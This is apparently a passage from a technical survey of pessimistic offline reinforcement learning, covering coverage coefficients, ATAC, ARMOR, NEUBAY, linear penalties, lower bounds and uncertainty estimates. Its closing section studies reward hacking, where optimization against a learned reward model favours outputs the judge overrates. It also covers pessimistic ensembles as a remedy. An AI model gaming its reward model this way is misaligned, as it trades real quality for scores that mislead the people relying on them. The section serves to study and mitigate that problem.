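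L(π, f) + β × (average squared Bellman error of f on the data), where L(π, f) = E_μ[f(s, π) − f(s, a)].

L is the estimated advantage of π's actions over the recorded ones, and β sets how closely the critic must fit the recorded rewards and transitions. The learner picks the policy with the highest L against its own critic. With unlimited data, this policy is never worse than μ, for the following reasons:

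1. The true Q-function of π has no Bellman error, and its L equals (1 − γ) times the true difference in return, J(π) − J(μ). The critic's L can't be higher than this, because the critic minimizes a sum whose second term is never negative.
2. If π is μ itself, L is 0 for every critic, because the two actions it compares come from the same distribution.
3. The learner could have picked μ, so the policy it does pick has an L of at least 0. Its true return is then at least that of μ.

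The argument holds for every β ≥ 0, provided that the candidate functions include each policy's true Q-function and the candidate policies include μ. At β = 0 the critic does not use rewards, and ATAC nearly imitates the behavior policy. Absolute pessimism guarantees improvement only for well-chosen settings. In one of Cheng and colleagues' benchmark tasks, ATAC beat the behavior policy for every β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version beat it only in a narrow range. They suggest starting at β = 0 and raising it gradually during trials in the real environment.

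The behavior policy isn't always the right standard. A robot's dataset may come from other tasks, so that matching the recorded behavior would be pointless. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow any reference policy π_ref, even one that takes actions missing from the data. Their method, ARMOR, keeps the set of models M that fit the data nearly as well as the best one and computes

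π̂ = argmax over π of [min over M of J_M(π) − J_M(π_ref)],

where J_M is the return under model M. The reference policy scores exactly 0 under every model, so the winner scores at least 0. If the set contains the true model, the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, whatever the data covers.

Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five states. The leftmost state gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1. All the recorded runs go left, but the reference policy goes right. A typical pessimistic method goes left. ARMOR goes right because some models that fit the data put a large reward on the right, and under those models a policy that goes left does much worse than the reference.

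ARMOR would make the same choice if the rightmost state actually gave 0. It would then earn 0 instead of 0.1, and its guarantee would still hold, because the reference earns 0 too. ARMOR takes the unrecorded action because the reference does, not because it has learned that the action is good. In the two-action bandit, ARMOR also matches the reference, whether the reference always chooses A, always chooses B, or flips a coin. The coin flip happens to minimize worst-case regret.

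A reference outside the data also weakens ARMOR's guarantee against other policies. The bound on ARMOR's loss relative to a comparator π is proportional to √C(π) + √C(π_ref), where C is a version of the coverage coefficient that is never larger than C^π and can be smaller. If the comparator's coefficient is 4 and the reference is the behavior policy, with a coefficient of 1, the sum is 3. If the reference's coefficient is 100 instead, the sum is 12, so the same guarantee requires 16 times as much data. If the reference's coefficient is infinite, only the guarantee against the reference remains.

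### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Gaps in a dataset can also help a pessimistic learner. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), pessimistic agents behaved well even when they learned from wrong rewards. This happens because pessimism gives an agent a reason to stay among recorded states and actions for the whole run, which is the "survival instinct" of the title. If the data is biased because the people who collected it mostly avoided bad behavior, an agent that stays within the data will mostly avoid it too.

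Suppose a driving log contains only cars that stay on the road, and someone replaces every recorded reward with 0. In MOReL, any unrecorded action leads to the HALT state, which might give −1 per step. With γ = 0.9, staying within the log is worth 0 and leaving it is worth about −10, so the learned policy keeps the car on the road even though the recorded rewards had nothing to do with the road. A reward of −0.5 at every recorded step would also keep the car on the road, since staying within the log would be worth −5.

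A good result from a pessimistic learner is therefore weak evidence that its rewards were right. ATAC at β = 0, the extreme case, uses no rewards and still matches the behavior policy. The same incentive hurts performance when the data lacks good behavior, because the agent avoids unrecorded improvements as well as unrecorded crashes.

### Policies that adapt after deployment

The two-world argument assumes that the learner never sees the result of choosing B. But a deployed policy can often observe its own rewards and react to them without being retrained. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) uses this feedback instead of pessimism. It trains a policy to maximize the average return over many plausible models of the environment, and the policy chooses each action based on everything it has seen so far in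 the run.

In the two-action bandit, suppose a run lasts 100 rounds and the policy tries B once. If B gives 1, the policy sticks with it and gets a total reward of 100. If B gives 0, the policy returns to A and gets 49.5, compared with 50 for always choosing A. Its worst-case regret is therefore 0.5 over the run, or 0.005 per round, while the pessimistic policy's is 0.5 per round. Trying B increases the expected total reward if the probability that B is good exceeds about 1%, compared with 50% for a single choice.

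Ni and colleagues tested a noisier version in which both arms give a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The recorded arm gives 1 half of the time, and the other arm doesn't appear in the data. They trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict the rewards. The networks' predictions were close for the recorded arm but differed about ten times as much for the other. With a large penalty on this disagreement, the learned policy always chose the recorded arm. Without a penalty, it briefly tried the other arm and then settled on the better one. Trying the other arm lost a little reward when that arm was worse and gained much more when it was clearly better.

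The method has limits that the bandit example does not show. The policy must be able to see its rewards while it acts and to survive a bad trial. The ensemble has no evidence about the missing arm, so its range of predictions depends on how the networks are initialized and how they generalize. If all of them predicted a low reward, the policy would have little reason to try the arm.

Ni and colleagues extended the idea to simulated robots with an algorithm called NEUBAY, which they tested on 33 datasets from standard benchmarks. The scores below are averages on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100. The last two rows compare NEUBAY with the best other method that learns a model of the environment.

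| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL, walking and running | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, finding a way through a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

A pessimistic method has the highest average on every benchmark, but NEUBAY has the best score on 7 individual datasets, and 3 of these gains are statistically significant. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behavior, 5 of the 7 with moderately good behavior and fairly wide coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with moderately good but narrow behavior. Its results also varied on poor data. On data from a randomly acting two-legged walker, it scored 34.1, against a previous best of 27.9, but on similar data from a running robot it scored 37.0, against 45.4 for the best pessimistic method.

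### How strong should the penalty be?

Early theory partly answered the question. According to Xiao and colleagues, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare proved a form of LCB's basic guarantee in 2020. The bound on the loss relative to any action includes twice that action's penalty, so overly large penalties weaken the guarantee. If the penalties are too small to cover the errors, the guarantee no longer applies.

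In practice, the learner often subtracts λ times the ensemble's disagreement from each predicted reward, so the coefficient λ sets how pessimistic it is. Suppose 80 of 100 models predict that B gives 1 and the other 20 predict 0. The mean is 0.8, and the standard deviation, which measures the disagreement, is 0.4. A learner that makes a single choice prefers B to A's certain 0.5 as long as λ is below 0.75. At λ = 0 the learner is Bayesian, and at a high λ it behaves like a pessimist. If the models are evenly split, B's mean is only 0.5, so any positive λ makes the learner choose A.

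Ni and colleagues added such a penalty to NEUBAY and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They divided the disagreement by its average on the data to make λ comparable across datasets. The table gives the average scores, excluding Adroit and AntMaze tasks where the method scored zero.

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
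| NeoRL, walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

This is the most direct evidence here that too much pessimism does harm, because only the penalty changes. The comparison somewhat favors λ = 0, since Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty. Strong penalties lowered the score substantially on 6 of 8 datasets with poor behavior and made little difference on data that included expert behavior, as expected from the bandit.

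The averages also hide large gains from penalties on some datasets. With a different λ for each dataset, the score rose from 54.2 to 105.8 on moderately good behavior from a hopping robot, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on data from people handling a pen. AntMaze shows that the form of pessimism matters as well as its strength. Every penalty in the table ruined NEUBAY's performance on AntMaze, yet the best method there is a pessimistic one that lowers its value estimates in another way.

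Removing the penalty is also risky unless something else prevents overestimation, and NEUBAY relies on long simulated runs to do this. A learner usually stops a simulated run after a few steps and adds an estimate of the remaining value, which is often too high for unfamiliar situations. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 0.6% after 512. NEUBAY continues a run until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the dataset, often for 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered this limit to a level that 10% of the recorded pairs exceed, runs became much shorter, and the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

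Very broad data can make a penalty unnecessary. Ni and colleagues cite two examples from Atari video games in which ordinary methods without pessimism learned well from 50 million and 200 million recorded steps. They also cite a 2024 experiment that made a pessimistic method optimistic. The modified method did well on random data from the running robot but worse on the other D4RL tasks.

All these comparisons are weakened by using the true environment to choose settings. Ni and colleagues chose NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing the resulting policies there, which is common practice for the pessimistic methods too. A user with only a dataset can't do this, and so can't tell whether a stronger penalty would double the score or ruin it. For safety-critical applications, Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty.

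## Can a learner judge actions it has never seen?

The two-world argument assumes that nothing connects an untried action to the recorded ones, but people usually draw such connections. If two drugs have each worked alone, a doctor has some idea of what a smaller dose of both will do, even if no patient has received the combination. A learner can generalize similarly if it describes each action by a few features and assumes that these determine the reward. The data then has to cover the features rather than every action, so an untried action can be as predictable as one with hundreds of entries.

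### From actions to feature directions

A feature map φ(s, a) describes each state-action pair by a list of d numbers, such as the doses of d drugs. In the simplest model, the mean reward is linear in these numbers:

r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ = φ_1θ_1 + … + φ_dθ_d.

The learner knows φ but not the coefficients θ. It can estimate them by ridge regression, which looks for the coefficients that best fit the recorded rewards and adds a small cost, set by λ, for large coefficients. Each entry carries information about θ only in the direction of its own feature vector. A matrix keeps the total:

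Λ = Σ φφᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over all entries and I is the identity matrix. The penalty for a state-action pair is

Γ(s, a) = β × √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)).

The square root measures how little data there is in the direction of φ(s, a), and β sets how cautious the learner is. Jin and colleagues use this penalty in PEVI, with λ = 1 and a separate matrix for each step.

The earlier theory is the special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature. The penalty then reduces to β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data, so an untried pair gets the full penalty β.

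Sharing features can save a great deal of data. Jin and colleagues show that if K recorded runs cover the feature directions that the optimal policy uses, PEVI's loss is at most of order d^(3/2) H²/√K, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and H is the number of steps in each run. The bound does not depend on the number of states.

### An example with three directions

Suppose the features are the doses of three drugs and θ = (0.6, 0.5, 0.6). The data covers 400 patients who received one unit of the first drug and 400 who received one unit of the second. Nobody received the third. With λ = 1, Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries 401, 401 and 1. For the table, suppose also that the recorded rewards average exactly to their true means.

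| Doses | Entries | True value | Estimate | Uncertainty | Lower bound with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 400 | 0.60 | 0.599 | 0.050 | 0.549 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 400 | 0.50 | 0.499 | 0.050 | 0.449 |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0) | 0 | 0.77 | 0.768 | 0.049 | 0.719 |
| (0.7, 0, 0.7) | 0 | 0.84 | 0.419 | 0.701 | −0.282 |

The pessimistic learner chooses (0.7, 0.7, 0), a treatment that no patient has received and that beats the best recorded one by 0.17. This treatment is about as uncertain as the recorded ones because it uses only directions with plenty of data. An LCB learner that treated the actions as unrelated would choose the first drug alone.

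The best treatment in the table, (0.7, 0, 0.7), gets the lowest score, partly because of pessimism and partly because ridge regression sets the third drug's coefficient to zero when it has no data on that drug. A greedy learner would therefore reject this treatment too. Even if both mixtures had correct estimates, a pessimistic learner would reject it for any β above about 0.11. A valid interval here needs a β of at least 0.6, because the estimate of the third coefficient is off by 0.6 and its uncertainty is 1.

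More patients on the first two drugs would not change this, because the uncertainty of (0.7, 0, 0.7) cannot fall below 0.70. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the treatment's true value could be anything in that range without affecting the data. The two-world argument still applies, but to a direction instead of an action.

The value 0.70 depends on λ, and would be 7.0 with λ = 0.01. Using the ridge term amounts to assuming that unknown coefficients are not large, which the data cannot confirm for the third drug.

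### Coverage measured by errors

A policy that always chooses (0.7, 0.7, 0) has an infinite C^π, because its share of the data is zero. The ratio of occupancy to data is the wrong measure here, since it ignores what the entries for one action reveal about another. Jiang and Xie describe two coefficients that, like the one Xie and colleagues use, compare a function's errors where the policy goes with its errors on the data. For a set F of candidate Q-functions, let e_f(s, a) be the Bellman error of f under policy π. In a one-step problem, this is simply the predicted reward minus the true mean reward. The coefficients are

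C^sq = max over f in F of E_{d^π}[e_f²] / E_μ[e_f²],

C^avg = max over f in F of (E_{d^π}[e_f])² / E_μ[e_f²].

Both can be finite even when C^π is infinite, because a restricted set of functions may contain no function that fits the data well but is inaccurate at the untried action.

In the example, a linear function's error is φ·u, where u is the error in its coefficients. Half of the data falls on each of the first two drugs, so the mean squared error on the data is (u_1² + u_2²)/2. At (0.7, 0.7, 0), the squared error is 0.49(u_1 + u_2)². The ratio of this error to the error on the data is largest when u_1 = u_2, which gives a C^sq of 1.96. Each recorded treatment has a C^sq of 2, so the untried mixture has slightly better coverage. For (0.7, 0, 0.7), an error in the third coefficient alone changes the prediction but adds no error on the data, so C^sq is infinite.

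C^avg takes the average before squaring, so errors can cancel. Suppose a policy's features are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for half of the patients and (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) for the other half. C^sq is infinite because both vectors have a nonzero third component. But their mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so C^avg is 1. The policy's average reward is 0.55 whatever the third coefficient is, so the learner can know the policy's value without knowing which half of the patients benefits more.

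Not every method can take advantage of this. PEVI penalizes each state-action pair separately, so its guarantee needs data in every direction the comparator uses. Bellman-consistent pessimism evaluates whole policies, so it needs data only in the direction of the comparator's average features.

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, prove a similar guarantee for one-step problems and show that the shape of the set of plausible coefficients also matters. In their setting, the set used by Bellman-consistent pessimism is a ball once each direction is rescaled by the amount of data in it. They recommend a box instead, which reduces to LCB when actions share no features. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound for the box is never worse than the bound for the ball, and it is ten times smaller if the comparator uses only one of 100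 rescaled directions.

### If the features are wrong

These guarantees require the true coefficients to lie in the learner's set of plausible ones. If the reward is not linear in the features, no true coefficients exist, and the calculated lower bound may be higher than the true value.

Suppose the first two drugs interact badly, so that (0.7, 0.7, 0) gives 0.27 instead of 0.77. No patient took both, so the data, the estimates and the penalties stay the same. The learner still computes a lower bound of 0.719 and chooses the mixture, which is 0.33 worse than the first drug alone. With 40,000 patients per drug instead of 400, this invalid bound would rise to about 0.765, so more data would make the learner more confident in the wrong choice. LCB without shared features would have chosen the first drug.

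Testing the model on held-out entries wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the linear model fits every recorded treatment perfectly and errs only on treatments outside the data. The features replace missing evidence with an assumption, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that assumption is.

Problems with many steps need a stronger assumption. Jin and colleagues require a linear Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities are also linear in the features: P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·m(s′) for some unknown vector m(s′). This restricts which actions are possible. If the next-state probabilities add up to 1 for one unit of either drug, they would add up to 1.4 for (0.7, 0.7, 0), which is impossible. The example therefore works only as a one-step problem, although a mixture such as (0.5, 0.5, 0) would be possible in a problem with many steps.

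PEVI needs this condition because it subtracts a penalty at every step, and the penalized values are generally not linear in the features. The next regression has a correct linear answer only if the Bellman update turns any function, linear or not, into a linear one. Jiang and Xie note that this holds only in linear Markov decision processes.

### When correct values and good coverage are not enough

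A weaker assumption, called realizability, is that the learner's set of functions contains the right Q-functions. Realizability and good coverage are sufficient in one-step problems, but several lower bounds show that they are not when decisions follow one another.

*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that every policy's Q-function is linear in d known features and that the data are spread as evenly as possible over the feature directions. Even so, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error can take on the order of (d/2)^H samples, where H is the number of steps. With 10 features and 10 steps, that is nearly 10 million samples.

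This happens because errors multiply from step to step. Suppose there are four features and the data contains only actions that use one feature each. If all four estimated coefficients are 0.01 too high, the estimate for an untried action with features (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is 0.02 too high. Now suppose every recorded action at the previous step leads to a state where the policy takes that untried action. All four coefficients at the previous step are then 0.02 too high, and those at the step before are 0.04 too high. After ten such steps, an error of 0.01 has grown to about 10. In a linear Markov decision process, the function each regression estimates is exactly linear in the features, and PEVI's bound adds the errors instead of multiplying them.

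Offline learning can be hard even when the data has no noise. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) lets the learner see the exact reward and transition probabilities for every state-action pair in its dataset. Someone who knows the class of problems, but not which one the learner faces, chooses the pairs in advance. The learner may still need on the order of (1/(1 − γ))^d pairs, where γ is the discount factor and d is the number of features. For γ = 0.9 and d = 10, that is 10 billion pairs.

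The difficulty arises because an action's value is defined through the value of the next state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and value is a single feature times an unknown weight θ. An action with feature 0.9 gives no reward and leads to a state where the feature is 1. The Bellman equation is then 0.9θ = 0 + 0.9 × θ, which is true for every θ, so even a perfect observation of this action gives no information about θ. An online learner could go to the next state and collect data there, but an offline learner needs the informative state-action pairs to be in its dataset already. In Zanette's problems, those pairs occupy an unknown and exponentially small part of the feature space.

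*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) rules out poor coverage as the explanation for both failures. Wang and colleagues cover the feature directions but not all the state-action pairs, and in Zanette's problems no dataset could keep C^π small for every policy. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead keep a similar coefficient at 16 or less for all policies and give the learner just two candidate functions, which include the Q-function of every policy. Any method still needs a number of samples that grows at least as the cube root of the number of states. With fewer, it can lose a constant fraction of the largest possible return. This result confirmed a conjecture by Chen and Jiang.

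The problem here is that the dataset covers too much. It includes states that no policy can reach, and these create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. When there are many states, a learner cannot tell from a small dataset which transitions are real. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for data collected by actual policies, where the number of samples needed grows either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an analysis of state aggregation and trajectory data, proves that recording complete runs instead of separate steps doesn't solve the problem when estimating a policy's value.

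Completeness, the condition that Bellman updates stay within the learner's set of functions, avoids these failures when the data covers every policy. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove that completeness is not enough when the data is only guaranteed to cover the optimal policy and the set only to contain the optimal Q-function.

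In the paper's example, a run starts with a choice between u and v. One has a slightly higher chance of a reward, by Δ, and leads through one of many intermediate states to a final state B, where the recorded action gives a reward of 1. The other leads through similar states to a final state A, where one of two untried actions gives a reward of 1, but the data doesn't show which. Both final states have an optimal value of 1, so the learner can't use those values to avoid A and has to find out which first action leads to B.

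The learner can do this by comparing the rewards of u and v, which requires on the order of 1/Δ² entries, or 10,000 if Δ is 0.01. It can also look for an intermediate state that appears both as the result of a first action and as the start of a later step, but this requires on the order of the square root of the number of states in entries. The optimal policy's coefficient is at most 2 throughout. The guarantee of Xie and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring the set to contain the Q-function of every candidate policy, not just the optimal one.

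### Penalties for neural networks

The linear penalty measures how far a prediction could change while the model still fits the data. This calculation relies on features fixed before anyone sees the data, but most large applications use neural networks, which learn their own features. No comparable formula with a guarantee exists for neural networks in general, because many networks can fit the same data and still make different predictions outside it.

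A common substitute uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as φ in the linear formula. Jiang and Xie point out that this breaks the theoretical guarantee. In the three-drug example, no training entry involves the third drug, so nothing in training requires the network to represent it. The last layer may map (0.7, 0, 0.7) to (0.7, 0), for which the uncertainty is 0.035. The treatment with the least evidence would then have a smaller penalty than any recorded treatment.

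The other common substitute is a deep ensemble, a group of networks with the same design that start from different random weights and are trained on the data in different orders. The spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests such methods on networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that calculating this spread does not explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs. If the networks all make similar errors, the spread is small even though the prediction is wrong.

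Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that an ensemble's spread can depend on the training procedure instead of the true uncertainty. Suppose each member is a linear model of the three drugs whose coefficients start at random values with standard deviation α. Training adjusts them step by step until the model fits the data exactly, but it never changes the third coefficient, because no entry involves the third drug. The members' predictions for (0.7, 0, 0.7) therefore have a standard deviation of 0.7α. The data give no basis for choosing between α = 1 and α = 0.01, but the first gives a standard deviation of 0.7, nearly equal to the linear formula's uncertainty, and the second gives 0.007, far below the uncertainty of the recorded treatments.

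Young also shows that the spread can vanish when training leads all members to the same answer. In one construction, every training example comes from a region where the outcomes are coin flips. A hidden bit determines the outcome in another region. No amount of training data reveals the bit, but an ensemble can agree completely about it. In Young's experiments, the spread fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed the same.

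Tests on unfamiliar inputs show that ensembles are useful but unreliable:

- *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) trained models of turbulent flow on one region of inputs and tested them on another, where errors rose sharply. The ensemble's uncertainty followed the errors better than that of most other methods. But it was overconfident at the border of the training data, which is where a modest improvement on recorded behavior is likely to lie.
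- *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles of graph networks, which work on data such as road or social networks, kept agreeing when the inputs shifted and their errors grew. Using an ensemble instead of a single network improved the standard score for probabilistic predictions by less than 3% in these cases.

A good score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence that a pessimistic learner's penalty is large enough, because setting the penalty requires an estimate of the size of the error. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods on datasets in which several people had labeled each item. Some methods that ranked near the top at one task ranked near the bottom at another. A method that is good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs may be poor at predicting how much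 error its lack of knowledge causes, because unfamiliar inputs are sometimes easier to predict than familiar-looking ones.

A penalty that is large enough for nearly all actions may still fail, because the learner picks the action with the highest penalized score. Among thousands of untried actions, the one it picks is likely to be one whose value the network overestimates and whose penalty is too small.

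## What does the limit imply for learned value judges?

Developers of language models face this selection problem whenever they use one model to grade another's outputs. The grader, a value judge that most papers call a reward model, is trained on human ratings or preferences. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N outputs for a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to write outputs that score well. Both methods favor outputs that the judge overrates, a problem known as reward hacking or overoptimization. Researchers have tried pessimism as a remedy.

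### Ratings as an offline dataset

| Offline learning | Value judge |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
| Action | Complete output |
| Dataset | Outputs that people rated or compared |
| Behavior policy | Whoever or whatever wrote those outputs |
| Estimated value | The judge's score r̂ |
| Lower confidence bound | r̂ − k·u, where u is the uncertainty and k the strength of the penalty |

The match is exact when a system picks one complete output for one prompt, because that is a contextual bandit. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) starts from this case. In a long conversation, each output also affects the next prompt, so the problem becomes a Markov decision process.

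Best-of-N selection adds a second coverage requirement, because the judge can only choose among the outputs the language model writes. If the model writes a certain good output once in 10,000 tries, that output has a 5% chance of being among 512 candidates.

The match is looser in three respects. The first is that raters often compare outputs instead of scoring them. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater prefers output A to output B with probability

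σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, for example, raters choose A 73% of the time. Adding the same constant to the reward of every output for a prompt leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can't show whether all the outputs are good or all are bad. Coverage also depends on which outputs raters compare. If they compare A with B and C with D a million times each, the results don't show whether A is better than C unless the outputs share features.

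The missing constant can make an ensemble that uses its members' lowest score no better than a single judge. If one member's scores for a prompt are all 10 points lower than the others', the lowest score always comes from that member. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each comparison close to zero.

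Raters also make mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, note that human annotators typically agree only 60–75% of the time. Random disagreement averages out as ratings accumulate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the loss of a pessimistic best-of-N rule shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data. But if most raters overrate long answers, more ratings reduce the judge's uncertainty without correcting its bias toward long answers.

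The judge's learned features determine which outputs count as covered. If the features capture length and tone but not the content of an argument, the penalty is small for a new argument in a familiar style and large for a familiar argument in an unusual dialect.

### A better output that loses

Suppose a judge scores two outputs. The familiar one has an estimated value of 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and the novel one has an estimated value of 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.30. Suppose also that both estimates are correct, so the novel output really is better. It wins only if

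0.90 − 0.30k > 0.60 − 0.05k, which means k < 1.2.

| k | Familiar output | Novel output | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Novel |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Novel |
| 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | Tie |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Familiar |

If u is the standard error of a normally distributed estimate, a lower bound with 95% confidence needs a k of about 1.64, so the familiar output scores higher. But if the two errors are independent and nothing else is known, the novel output has about an 84% chance of being better.

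More ratings of familiar outputs do not help the novel one, whose uncertainty stays at 0.30 unless it shares features with them. With four times as many ratings, the familiar output's uncertainty falls to 0.025, and the novel output wins only if k is below 1.09. With unlimited ratings, k has to be below 1.

The penalized score also doesn't show why a value is low. Suppose many people have rated a third output and found it poor, so its estimate is 0.32 with an uncertainty of 0.01. At k = 2 it scores 0.30, the same as the novel output, even though the novel output is probably good but uncertain. A language model trained on the scores alone learns to avoid both equally. A developer who keeps r̂ and u separate can still tell them apart.

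### A pessimistic estimator for comparisons

Zhu and colleagues extend the guarantee for pessimistic methods to comparison data. They assume an output's reward is linear in d known features, r(s, a) = θ*·φ(s, a). The feature vectors have length at most L, and the unknown coefficients θ* have length at most B and sum to zero.

The dataset contains n comparisons. For comparison i, let x_i be the difference between the two outputs' feature vectors. The estimator works as follows:

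1. Find the coefficients θ̂ that make the raters' recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. This is the maximum likelihood estimate.
2. Compute Σ = (1/n) × (x_1x_1ᵀ + … + x_nx_nᵀ), which records how well the comparisons cover each feature direction.
3. Keep every permitted θ for which √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f, where λ is a small positive number and f = C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).
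4. Score each policy by the lowest average reward it gets under any of these θ, and choose the policy with the highest score.

C is a constant, and δ is the permitted probability of error. The proof sets γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). This reflects the fact that when one output is far better than the other, nearly every rater chooses it, so it is hard to tell from their choices how much better it is. Raising LB from 1 to 3 lowers γ from 0.105 to 0.0025, and the bound then requires about 1,800 times as many comparisons.

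Because comparisons reveal only differences, the estimator measures rewards relative to a reference vector v. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Let z_π be the average feature vector of policy π's outputs, minus v. Leaving aside the limits on θ, the score is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·z_π − f × √(z_πᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z_π).

This has the form r̂ − k·u, where k is f and u is the square root. The reference matters because some features may never differ between compared outputs. If one output has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the first coefficient. The choice between them doesn't depend on that coefficient either, and subtracting (1, 0) from both vectors sets the first feature to zero, so its coefficient has no effect.

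With probability at least 1 − δ, the true coefficients θ* are among those kept in step 3, so every policy's score is a valid lower bound on its value relative to the reference. As in a bandit, the loss of the chosen policy π̂ relative to the optimal policy π* is then at most twice the penalty of π*:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f × √(z_π*ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z_π*).

Any other policy can replace π* as the comparator. With a suitable λ, f is of order √(d/n) for fixed γ and δ, so the loss shrinks as 1/√n if the comparisons in the data cover the comparator's average features. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

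If the comparisons do not cover those features, the bound never reaches zero. Suppose the best policy's average output differs from the reference by an amount c in a direction that no comparison covers. The bound is then at least 2CBc for any λ, even with unlimited comparisons of other outputs, because a small λ makes the square root large and a large λ makes f large.

### When the best output was never compared

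A new output can still be well covered, as Zhu and colleagues show in an example with four outputs.

| Output | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with output 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with output 1, and one with output 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | One with output 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | None |

In the single comparison with output 3, the rater has a 27% chance of choosing output 2, although output 2 is worse. If that happens and n is large, the maximum likelihood estimate gives the first feature a positive coefficient. A judge that uses this estimate without a penalty then picks output 1 or 2 and has a loss of at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 however many times raters compare outputs 1 and 2, and a direct calculation gives about 0.27.

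The pessimistic estimator gives outputs 1 and 2 a large penalty because the first coefficient depends on one comparison. Outputs 3 and 4 differ only in the second feature, as do outputs 1 and 2, so the n − 1 comparisons show that output 4 is better than output 3. With enough of them, the estimator picks output 4, which no rater has seen.

This example depends on correct, fixed features. Zhu and colleagues point out that real judges can adjust their features during training, which the paper's main theorem does not cover. For nonlinear rewards, the paper's error bound contains a term that does not shrink to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

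### Ensembles of judges

The first large tests estimated a judge's uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble. Coste and colleagues used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and ensembles of five judges. The judges had the same training data and pretrained network, and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. A larger judge with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters in choosing between pairs of outputs to produce the training comparisons, and later measured the true quality of the results. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement.

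Three rules combined the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 candidates, ensembles of small judges improved final quality over single judges by about 30% with clean comparisons and about 75% with noisy ones. The last two rules, which are pessimistic, showed no overoptimization. The mean showed some when the comparisons were noisy, because one judge's inflated score can raise it.

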